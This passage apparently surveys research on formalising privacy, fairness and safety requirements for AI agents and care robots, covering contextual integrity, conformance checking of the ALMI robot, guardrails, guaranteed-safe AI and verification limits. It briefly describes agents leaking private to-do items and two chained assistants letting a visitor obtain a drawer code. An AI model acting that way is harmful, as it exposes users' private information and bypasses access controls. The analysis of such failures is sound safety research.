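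The benchmark's norms are sometimes debatable. In one live run, the user asked the agent to check his to-do list and send a woman called Nora a quick message with the remaining items. The agent sent her all twelve. The benchmark counts four of them as leaks, including reminders about a plumber and a vet, but one could argue that the agent did what the user asked. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that such judgements may vary between cultures, organisations and users.

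For three of the agents, a simple instruction to name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing anything cut average leakage from 51.7% to 16.2% in scenarios they didn't refuse. The share of scenarios in which they included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that censored finished messages also reduced leakage, but it removed so much that this share fell to 22.5%, probably because it had no information about the task.

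Thornton and colleagues' gate would not have protected Nora's correspondent. The gate would let the agent fetch the to-do list, because the user is entitled to see his own list, and it doesn't control what the agent writes afterwards. A deterministic check on outgoing messages would need a label on every item showing who may read it, and few people will label their reminders that way.

### Does the theory fit agents?

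Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity for AI agents. Some argued for discarding it, because agents work in settings that have no established norms yet. Others considered the basic idea sound and wanted new ways to apply it. An agent may turn one instruction into actions across several services, and its behaviour may help shape what people expect there.

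Jenkins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that books a restaurant. The agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and it tries another. The first restaurant keeps the address, although it no longer has any dealings with the user. Barth and colleagues' logic could express the missing norm as a duty to delete the address if the booking fails. It is harder to decide whether such a norm exists and whom it binds.

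Benthall and Cummings object that the theory defines each norm for one subject and a definite piece of information. If a hospital shares a model trained on thousands of patients' records, it is unclear who the subject is and what information has flowed. They propose a sixth parameter for technical properties of a flow, such as the amount of random noise added to protect individuals. They also note that the theory has no general procedure for finding the norms of a new setting.

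Replacing the theory of contextual integrity seems premature, because it explains why it matters that the to-do list mixes work with private life. A reminder about the vet is harmless in itself but may not belong in a message to a colleague. However, the theory lacks a way for a program to tell which context each item came from.

### The same action for different purposes

Purpose is harder to formalise than the other limits because the permitted and the forbidden action can be identical. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that tells someone to stand up. This serves the person if the agent does it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be manipulating them if it does it mainly to meet an insurer's requirements. A rule about the action can't separate the two cases, because the words, the recipient and the moment can all be the same.

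Asking for a purpose helps to some extent. A policy can require the nurse to select "care after a fall" before she views a recording. The program then checks the declaration, and if it is false, the home can at least hold her accountable for it. Thornton and colleagues instead use a gate that ignores the text of a request, so no stated purpose can widen access. Roles and assigned relationships stand in for the transmission principle. This makes decisions predictable, but the gate treats a nurse who views a recording to provide care the same as one who views it out of curiosity.

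Purposes are easier to check when they belong to programs instead of people. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing used a language called Legalease to write privacy policies and a tool called Grok to track how user data flowed between programs. Together they checked millions of lines of code written by several thousand developers. A Legalease policy can forbid the use of a type of data for advertising, because a program that selects advertisements has that purpose regardless of who runs it. A general-purpose agent has no fixed purpose, so it may use the same calendar entry to plan a journey and later to answer an employer's question.

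In 2012, Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing proposed that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor can then compare a person's recorded actions with the plans that would serve the permitted purpose. A nurse's actions fit a plan for care if she views a recording and then examines the hip the resident landed on, but not if she views twenty recordings of one colleague's shifts and visits none of the residents. If she views one recording and does nothing more, her actions may fit both care and curiosity, so the audit is inconclusive.

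To check whether anyone has used the camera to monitor staff, the home would have to monitor its staff itself, by recording what each nurse watches and what she does next. Jenkins and colleagues describe this as a general tension, since the logs that make people accountable can also become a form of surveillance.

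## Checking a system against its social requirements

Even if a set of rules is consistent, a robot may not follow them. To check whether it does, engineers need a description of the robot's design that software can compare with the rules. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this step with ALMI, the home-care robot whose rules R1 to R3 cover meals, smoke alarms and falls.

### A robot that calls a minute late

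Engineers draw the design in RoboChart, a diagram language for the behaviour of robots. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation that one of the SLEEC checkers uses for rules. The design and the rules then both describe sequences of events and clock ticks. The design conforms to the rules if they allow every sequence it can produce. A model checker searches the design for sequences that the rules forbid and returns any it finds as a counterexample.

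In the example, the engineers have inadvertently given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. Checking this design against R3, which requires a call within four minutes of a fall, produces the following counterexample, with one tick per minute:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| before | It is mealtime. The robot finds that the user is free, tells her about the meal and starts fetching ingredients. |
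| 0 | The robot detects her on the floor. |
| 3 | It abandons fetching the ingredients. |
| 5 | It finds that she assents to a call, and calls for help. |

This fault occurs only if the user falls while the robot is doing another task, so a test in which the user falls while the robot is idle would miss it. The model checker searches for such coincidences automatically.

Calinescu and colleagues explain that the robot finishes its task first, but in the counterexample it abandons the task after three minutes and takes two more to call. The engineers could fix this by letting a fall interrupt the task immediately, so that the call comes after two minutes, or by shortening the later delay by a minute, so that the call comes after exactly four.

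### Why assent needs its own notion of conformance

Events such as "the robot calls" are the robot's actions, while measures such as *humanAssents* are information it needs. The rules don't prescribe how it gets that information. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies above a certain temperature. The robot doesn't need a thermometer to follow this rule if it can get the temperature another way.

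Standard notions of conformance don't make this distinction. In the translated rule, a reading of *humanAssents* comes between the fall and the call. A design that calls at the right time without that reading would fail, because the rule contains no matching sequence.

Deleting the readings from both descriptions would cause a worse problem. R3 would then allow the robot either to call within four minutes, which is right for users who assent, or to let four minutes pass without calling, which is right for those who don't. Because neither response would be tied to the user's answer, a robot that called against everyone's wishes would pass the check.

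Getir Yaman and colleagues extend the usual comparison for tock-CSP with a construct for measures. The robot may obtain a measure's value in any way, but its actions must fit that value.

The time of the reading also matters, because in the counterexample the robot doesn't learn that the user assents until five minutes after the fall. If she had already assented at the time of the fall, the call is late. If she refused at first and then changed her mind, R3 banned a call for four minutes and required nothing afterwards, so the robot did nothing wrong. The published verdict assumes that her answer would have been the same throughout the five minutes. That may be a reasonable assumption about a room's temperature, but it is less so about the answer of a frightened person on the floor.

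### From the rule to the running robot

Other tools can turn a verified RoboChart model into code. Calinescu and colleagues write that this ensures the guarantees carry over to the running robot. The guarantees carry over only if the translation is correct, and they cover only the parts of the robot that the model describes. ALMI also has guardrails, which are programs that monitor events and block actions while the robot runs, and components that learn from data.

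Part of a rule's meaning can get lost on the way. The repaired rule, R3′, bans a call for one minute if a responsive user does not assent. The guardrail for it, as Calinescu and colleagues describe it, would leave an unconscious person without help, as mentioned earlier. A comparison shows other differences too:

| Situation after a fall | R3′, together with the smoke rule | Guardrail as described |
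|---|---|---|
| The user assents | robot must call within 4 minutes | call allowed |
| She refused 30 seconds ago | no call yet | call blocked |
| She refused 5 minutes ago | call allowed | call blocked |
| She is unconscious | robot must call within 4 minutes | call blocked |
| She refuses, and a smoke alarm sounds after 30 seconds | robot must call between 1:00 and 2:30 | call allowed at once |

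The description omits the time limit and the condition about responsiveness. As the first row shows, a guardrail that only blocks actions can enforce a ban but can't cause the robot to call, so the duty to call has to come from elsewhere in the software.

Verification could catch the error in the fourth row if the model includes the guardrail and the engineers check it against the current rule, R3′. The check would then find a sequence in which an unconscious person lies on the floor for more than four minutes without a call. The original R3 would allow that sequence, because it bans the call for four minutes and then requires nothing. The published conformance check uses R3, so it would miss the guardrail's error. Using R3 does not affect the counterexample about the late call, in which the user assents.

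The examples of training data have the same gap. They distinguish falls "with and without user assent", which groups an unconscious person with someone who refuses.

This analysis rests on brief descriptions in a paper, and the prototype's code may well be correct. But programmers often work from brief descriptions, and a reviewer could easily miss what this one leaves out because it reads naturally. Calinescu and colleagues list traceability, the mapping from normative concepts to the robot's low-level actions, among their open challenges. An easy safeguard would be to keep every scenario that led to a repair as a test for the finished robot. This guardrail would then fail the unconscious-person test the first time somebody ran it.

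Engineers would have to repeat such tests after each change. Guardrails are separate from the robot's core software, so operators can revise or temporarily override them without retraining the robot. The old proof then no longer applies to the robot in use.

### Values as limits on a joint state

A check before deployment also can't establish how people will behave after a year with the system. Clinicians may stop reading the recommendations they approve, for example. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, uses control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, to include such changes. The thing to control is a joint state *x* of the technical system, its interface, its users and the institution around them. From one audit period to the next, the state changes according to

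*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ)

Here *u* stands for interventions, such as more human review or a return to an earlier version of the software, and *w* for disturbances, such as a new mix of patients. Nobody can observe the whole state, so the people in charge rely on imperfect measurements. Basir uses four, each with a limit that a governance board sets:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Sample limit |
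|---|---|---|
| Fairness drift, *D* | distance between the system's current predictions for a group and its predictions at a baseline date | at most 0.05 |
| Autonomy, *A* | 1 − (decisions without meaningful human review ÷ all decisions) | at least 0.80 |
| Cognitive burden, *C* | weighted sum of terms for switching, explanations and a workload questionnaire | no higher than the baseline |
| Clarity of explanations, *E* | users' average comprehension score | at least 4 out of 5 |

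The admissible region is the set of states in which all four measures are within their limits. If the state leaves this region, the board or an automatic procedure should choose the smallest intervention that brings it back. Calculating that intervention requires knowing *f*, and so predicting how a hospital's staff will respond to a new review procedure. Basir calls this optimisation illustrative and does not claim that the system will stay in the region.

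The approach has an advantage over a fixed list of domain assumptions because it treats people's reactions to the machine as something to be managed, but its formulas need work. Fairness drift measures change rather than unfairness. Suppose a triage system misses 5% of urgent cases in one group and 15% in another from the day it starts. If nothing changes, its drift is 0. If engineers later reduce the second figure to 5%, drift rises, and if it rises too far, the response may be to restore the old version. Basir separately limits the gap between groups' error rates, which would catch the original problem, but the definition of the admissible region does not include that limit.

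The symbol for autonomy has two definitions. The definition in the table gives 0.90 if the system decides 10 of 100 cases without review. The second subtracts from 1 the share of users' actions that are forced or irreversible, so it gives 0.75 if the interface forces 25 of a clinician's 100 actions and none are irreversible. The same hospital could pass under one definition and fail under the other. In the triage example, both definitions concern the clinicians' autonomy. In a care home, the first would give a perfect score if a nurse reviewed every case, even if the nurse overruled every resident.

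The rule for updating the limits also has an unintended effect:

limits next period = current limits ∪ {new or revised limits}

The sign ∪ means the new set contains everything from both of the sets it combines. If a board relaxes a limit from 0.05 to 0.08, the old limit stays in the set and still applies. Taken literally, the formula allows the board to tighten limits but never to loosen them.

Basir presents three case studies of hospital triage, cooperating autonomous vehicles and a government system that decides who is eligible for benefits. Each describes which safeguards would belong at which level of the framework, but none includes a simulation, a deployment or data. In the sample scorecard, the column for whether a system is within its limits is empty. Basir leaves building and evaluating such a system to future work.

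### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees as well as monitoring. They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in highly capable AI systems, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
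- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, collective deliberation would decide this.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

This approach is close to Seshia and colleagues' scheme. Its world model corresponds to their environment model, and its safety specification to the property they check.

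The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. If ε is one in a thousand, a proof that covers 1,000 steps supports a confidence of only about 37%. If ε is one in a million, the figure is 99.9%. The value of the proof therefore depends heavily on ε, which someone has to estimate from evidence about the world.

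Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest nondeterminism instead, which requires the specification to hold for every action on a list of things a person might do. If the list for the medicine drawer includes nurses sharing their codes, no design that relies only on codes can pass. If the list omits code sharing, such a design may pass, but the proof doesn't cover nurses who share their codes.

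Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0, the assumptions remain implicit in the training data. Higher levels include simulators produced by machine learning, causal models that experts have fully audited, and verified abstractions of the laws of physics. At level 5, no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. A single system can combine levels. They suggest that engineers might treat sensors at level 5, but say this rigour is not available for social phenomena.

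One scale for specifications runs from none at all to a complete encoding of everything people might want. "Harm" is hard to formalise because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. A specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from such a system.

### Has the problem only moved?

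In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, argues that this approach has only "moved [the problem] around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer researchers to spend that time examining specific threats directly. He also thinks AI models have far too many parameters for current verification tools.

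The approach avoids the problem with parameters because it doesn't require anyone to verify them. A checker can instead examine what the AI system produces, such as a plan or a program. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) sets out the conditions for this. The checker must be sound, meaning that whatever it accepts meets the approved formal specification. It may reject some good results, which takes extra time but doesn't reduce safety. Such rejections generally have to be tolerated because, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues, no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. But soundness is relative to the approved specification, so a sound checker for R3 would accept a robot that abandons an unconscious person.

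Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and explicit assumptions are useful because other people can challenge them. But Hatfield-Dodds's direct study of threats can also state its assumptions, so this reply doesn't show that building a full world model is a better use of effort.

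They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is stronger evidence that such models can exist than that people can inspect them. A model good enough to carry out one plan may also leave out side effects that matter for safety. The argument does not apply to a care robot, which can hurt someone without a complicated plan.

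Much of the dispute concerns how ambitious the specification should be. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Defenders of provable safety answer that a machine can meet a much narrower requirement, which is to refuse any sequence that an approving body has not digitally signed. Software can check the signature, but the body's experts must judge whether the sequence is harmless, and the proof does not cover their judgment.

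Defenders also point out that bridges rarely collapse, even though engineers have only approximate models of steel and soil, and that software could prove that a new design follows the established rules. Critics reply that these rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who searched for a design that followed every rule and still collapsed could probably find one, and an AI system that optimises against a specification might do the same by accident. The rules for ALMI support the critics' argument, because the original R3 worked for users who gave a clear answer but was written without considering users who said nothing.

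Another objection is that even if anyone can check a proof about a system's design, the buyer still has to know that the machine's wiring and software match that design. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect either. Defenders propose tamper-resistant hardware and verifiable records of how each component was made. These could help show which guardrail a robot is running, but not whether it is the right one.

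### What the work had produced by 2026

Progress has been fastest on proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), AI agents proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel. The run took about 16 days, and people did nothing except start it. Software checked each proof, so nobody had to trust the agents. However, the lemmas were already exact mathematical statements, unlike the requirements of a care home. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research aims, notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

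*Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme on this approach, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It includes six teams from fields such as law, economics and philosophy, who study how specifications and verification can reflect societal values. Another part was meant to deploy AI in real physical settings with quantitative safety guarantees, but ARIA has since moved its main focus to cybersecurity and put more effort into general tools. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the aim as an open-source toolkit that many AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and other artefacts.

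After updating its plans in May 2026, ARIA still described demonstrations in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials as future work. The change of focus to cybersecurity makes proofs easier, because much of a program's environment consists of other programs, whose behaviour can be described exactly. It also postpones the question of how to model nurses and residents. For the cybersecurity work, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify critical components and another team to attack them. An attacker can look for weaknesses that a proof can't reveal because the builders' world model omits them.

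## Requirements that cannot all be met or fully checked

Most of the faults described so far were mistakes that people could correct once they noticed them. The limits in this section are mathematical. No system can meet certain combinations of requirements, and no general procedure can check certain properties. Each of these results depends on assumptions, and some papers make claims that go beyond what they prove.

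### One equation and two groups

Suppose a company's care homes have 1,000 residents with dementia and 1,000 without. Over the next year, 500 of those with dementia and 200 of those without will fall, so the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. A program flags the residents it predicts will fall, and staff stop flagged residents from going for walks alone.

A flag should mean the same thing in both groups, which requires equal precision (the share of flagged residents who fall). The program should also make mistakes equally often in both groups. This requires equal miss rates (the share of fallers it fails to flag) and equal false positive rates (the share of non-fallers it flags).

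Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why these demands conflict. Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people. The program correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − miss rate) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who do not fall, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

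With a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, the figures are:

| | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Will fall | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not fall | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Among residents who would not have fallen, those with dementia are four times as likely to lose their walks. The company could lower this group's false positive rate to 0.05 and keep the same precision, but the program would then miss 400 of the 500 in the group who fall. If it lowered the false positive rate but kept the miss rate at 0.2, precision would rise to 0.94 for residents with dementia and stay at 0.80 for the others, so a flag would no longer indicate the same risk of falling in both groups.

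This conflict lay behind a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as their white counterparts. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that the score had equal precision for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova examined, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, this difference in reoffending alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap.

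*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. It requires calibration, meaning that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 fall, and likewise for every other score. It also requires fallers to have the same average score in both groups, and non-fallers to do the same. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, which is 0.5 for people with dementia and 0.2 for people without it. If fallers average 0.7 in both groups, non-fallers must average 0.3 in the group with dementia and 0.075 in the other, so the requirement for non-fallers fails. When base rates differ, all the requirements can be met only if every faller scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

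### Ways around the conflict

Equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the conflict, but designers can seldom arrange either. The conflict remains even if a nurse makes the final decision, because the result applies to human decisions too.

Designers could instead accept rates that are nearly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of precision, miss rates and false positive rates that stay within a given tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Even the care homes, whose base rates differ by 30 points, could stay within this tolerance if the program were better. With a precision of 0.95 for residents with dementia and 0.90 for the others, and a miss rate of 0.2 for both, the false positive rates would be 4.2% and 2.2%. Kleinberg and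 colleagues had shown that as the tolerance shrinks to zero, either the base rates must become equal or the predictions must become perfect.

Even with a gap of only two points, the program would wrongly flag residents with dementia almost twice as often as other residents, which is about the ratio ProPublica objected to. The company has to decide whether the difference or the ratio matters more.

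Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all the constraints. They often found some, but they found none for one outcome in a Ukrainian language exam, where the rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys. These rates are only about six points apart, but the boys' rate is two and a half times the girls'. The search used the true outcomes, so it shows that a fair selection exists in many datasets, but not that a program could find one using only what is known beforehand.

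Adding a requirement that the program flag the same share of each group makes things harder. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derived a limit for this case. For a yes-or-no decision, it becomes:

hit rate − false positive rate ≤ (gap in shares flagged + largest gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates

The left side is 0 for random flags and 1 for perfect ones. The program in the table scores 0.60 and 0.75. If the company required equal error rates and allowed a gap of 5 percentage points in the shares flagged, the score could not exceed 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.17.

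Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness, but they count every difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness. If residents with dementia are older on average, a criterion that compares ages detects a difference even if the program ignores age. Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite checklist is enough when only a limited class of criteria matters, such as averages of a fixed list of features.

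The company can also change what happens to flagged residents. If they get a handrail and balance training, a false positive costs the company money but does the resident little harm. The equation still holds, but unequal false positive rates no longer mean unequal restrictions. Families might then care more about the miss rate, since the residents the program misses get no help.

### Conflicting measures and conflicting values

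*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) argues that a trade-off between two measures need not be a conflict between the values they stand for. It considers trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and between accuracy and interpretability. In one example, a healthcare algorithm used patients' spending as a proxy for their medical needs, and this proxy was particularly poor for Black patients. A fairness constraint could therefore make the algorithm worse at predicting spending but better at finding the patients who needed care.

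Several models may also be about equally accurate but differ in fairness, in which case a fairness constraint might barely reduce accuracy. A gain on a fairness measure can reverse over time. If a bank equalises its lending by approving people who can't repay, their defaults damage their credit scores, and the original gap may widen.

Only part of this argument carries over to conflicts between fairness measures. Chouldechova's equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any outcome, however poorly chosen, but the base rates come from records. Suppose staff recorded every fall among residents with dementia but only half of those among the others, who often get up by themselves. The true base rates would be 0.5 and 0.4. If the precision and miss rate were the same when measured against actual falls, the false positive rates would be 0.20 and 0.13, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 7.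 In other cases, better records could widen the gap. Like Arrow's theorem about voting, the equation shows that certain demands are incompatible, but it doesn't show that anyone should make them all.

### Robots that no general checker can judge

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) presents a theorem that no general procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it always acts well. The paper describes an agent's history as an alternating sequence of actions and perceptions, and a set of rules as the set of histories that count as good. The theorem applies to rules that forbid something and always leave a good action available. It uses a consequence of Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

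The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof of the theorem, which can be adapted to the medicine drawer. For any program M, we can write robot software that keeps the drawer closed while running M in the background and opens it to everyone if M stops. The robot is safe exactly when M never stops, so a checker that worked for every robot would solve Turing's halting problem.

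M could, for example, search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a program like this to show that the safety of a few lines of code can depend on an open problem in mathematics.

Jilk's theorem also needs the assumption that some program can follow the rules. Suppose the rules require the agent to state, at step *n*, whether program number *n* ever stops. Although a correct answer always exists, no program can give it every time, so a checker that rejected every agent would always be right. Rules for real robots usually satisfy this assumption, so its omission matters little.

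Pérez-Acle adds that some rules are harder to check than others. If the rule is "never open the drawer without a code", anyone who watches long enough will see a violation if there is one, but no amount of watching can prove that the robot will never break it. If the rule is "answer every call eventually", watching can't confirm a violation either, because the answer might still come. The deadlines in SLEEC rules make such violations detectable. If a robot must call support within two minutes, a monitor can report a violation once two minutes pass without a call.

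### Staying within a checkable class

These theorems concern procedures that must work for *every* program, but a robot does not have to run an arbitrary program in the background. The earlier proof about the medicine drawer was possible because the software involved is simple. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) therefore propose building AI systems from parts and operations with proven properties, instead of verifying arbitrary systems afterwards.

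A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always stops, so a checker could in principle try all 2*ᴸ* inputs of *L* bits. But even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, and the number of such images has 237 digits. Limits on time and memory make other systems checkable too, but checking them can take a similar amount of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must run them for essentially the whole time limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* places verifying the safety of bounded agents among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for those. These results describe worst cases, and Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty comes mostly from programs designed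 to be hard to check.

Using a filter takes less effort. Melo and colleagues' filter checks each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable one with an approved default. Jilk describes a similar filter for actions. Engineers would need to verify it only once, even if the agent keeps learning. But a filter needs a permitted action for every situation, and ALMI's original rules did not always provide one when a smoke alarm followed a fall. Doing nothing is also not a safe default when a rule requires the robot to call for help.

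Such guarantees may not survive when engineers combine systems. An AI model that always stops may run in a loop that never stops, although a limit on the number of steps fixes this. Safety is harder to preserve. Suppose one assistant gives drawer codes only to registered programs, and another opens the drawer for anyone with a valid code. Each may be harmless alone, but if the second is a registered program, a visitor could ask it to fetch a code and open the drawer. *Pandora's Toolbox* concludes more generally that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. Building from proven parts therefore works only for properties that are preserved when the parts are combined.

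### A theorem about complexity

Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verifiers face limits even when they check a single decision. The Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for the results of a million coin tosses. In Hasan's model, *x* encodes an input, the system's output and a policy, and P(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy.

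The theorem applies to any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For every large enough *n*, the system can't prove a statement of the form "P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*". If it could, a short program could go through the proofs, find the first such statement and print its *x*. The program needs only a fixed description of the proof system and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits. So *x* would have a description much shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts K(*x*) > *n*.

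Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a fixed verifier can't prove that a case's complexity exceeds a certain limit, but his argument doesn't involve compliance. Suppose the policy is that the drawer must be closed at midnight, and one bit of the robot's log records whether it was. Half of all possible logs comply, and some of these are enormously complex, yet a verifier can certify any of them by reading that bit, without having to prove that the log is complex.

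The paper recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision. This makes sense because many policies concern a finite record, for which such proofs exist. If Hasan's conclusion were right, the difficult cases would have no proof to attach.

Pérez-Acle proves a sounder limit of this kind, that every correct rulebook of *n* bits omits some compliant program of about *n* bits. The result holds because compliance covers everything a program will ever do. A checker for open-ended software will therefore always reject some acceptable programs, however many rules are added. This is acceptable for a care home, which needs a checkable list that includes the programs it must run and excludes those it must refuse. Programs in between can stay off the list.

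### Can anyone specify harm completely?

The checks above take the rules as given. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that for harm, nobody can write a complete set of rules. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless. Its entropy, H(O), measures in bits how uncertain the classification of a random situation is. The mutual information, I(O; spec), measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is:

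I(O; spec) < H(O)

If half of all situations are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that classifies 90% of each kind correctly provides 0.53 bits, and one that classifies everything correctly provides the full bit. Mutual information cannot exceed H(O), and it equals H(O) exactly when the specification determines whether each situation is harmful, so the claim depends on the inequality being strict (< rather than ≤).

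In a proof sketch, Young argues that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would fully determine what is harmful, which contradicts this.

"External" could mean here that the specification does not decide what is harmful, which is plausible but doesn't rule out a specification that matches harm perfectly. If Ann tosses a coin and Bob writes down the result, the toss is external to Bob's note, yet the note contains all the information about it. "External" could also mean that harm contains information the specification lacks. The theorem then follows, but only because the premise already contains the conclusion. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about a territory. But a specification of harm needs only one correct label for each situation, and a short rule can label infinitely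 many situations.

Young also proposes I(O; spec) ÷ H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning better alignment. But a specification that swapped the labels "harmful" and "harmless" for every situation would score a perfect 1, even though a robot that followed it would do as much harm as possible. It would score 1 because the correct labels can be recovered by swapping them back.

The paper's medical triage example is more convincing. A system told to "minimise harm" has to choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. Some people would want to minimise the worst injury and others the total. Young measures this ambiguity as the entropy of the possible meanings, which is 1 bit if opinion is evenly divided between the two. The example shows that no specification can match everyone's idea of harm. But the theorem assumes a single true classification,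 which may not exist if people mean different things by "harm". Once the hospital's staff choose one meaning, they may be able to specify it well.

Specifications of harm often turn out to be incomplete, as ALMI's first rule about falls did, but this experience does not prove that every specification must be incomplete. Young concedes that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference, and suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm. Young repeats the claim in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), and proposes safety limits that hardware enforces whatever the software does. A weak motor, for example, could prevent a robot's arm from crushing a hand, which is harm under almost any definition, but it would not help anyone decide whether locking a resident's door at night harms her.

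## Social meanings that a specification leaves out

A care robot asks two residents who have fallen whether it may call for help, and both say yes. One wants help, while the other says yes because a nurse is standing over her and she doesn't want to be a nuisance. If the robot's rules record only the answer, they treat the two women alike. Fish and Stark (2021) explain in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* that conclusions drawn from a model can depend only on information inside the model. If two situations call for different responses but look identical in the model, the model's conclusion must be wrong for at least one of them. Much of the criticism of formal models of values concerns such omissions and whether adding more formulas would repair them.

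### Five traps

Research on fair machine learning usually defines fairness as a property of an algorithm's inputs and outputs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness belongs to whole institutions, such as courts. They describe five "traps" for designers who leave the institution out. Their main example is a score that estimates whether a defendant released before trial will fail to appear in court.

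| Trap | What the model omits | In the court example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | the people who turn the system's output into a decision | the judge, who may ignore the score |
| Portability | differences between the original setting and a new one | another district's concerns about fairness |
| Formalism | the procedural, contextual and disputed parts of a concept | a defendant's chance to challenge the score |
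| Ripple effect | changes that the technology causes in behaviour and values | judges who start deferring to the score |
| Solutionism | the option of not using technology | releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default |

A simple example shows how the framing trap works. Suppose the score labels 30% of defendants in each of two groups as high-risk, and judges detain only people with that label. If they detain 90% of the labelled defendants in one group and 60% in the other, they detain 27% of the first group and 18% of the second, even though the score labels both groups at the same rate.

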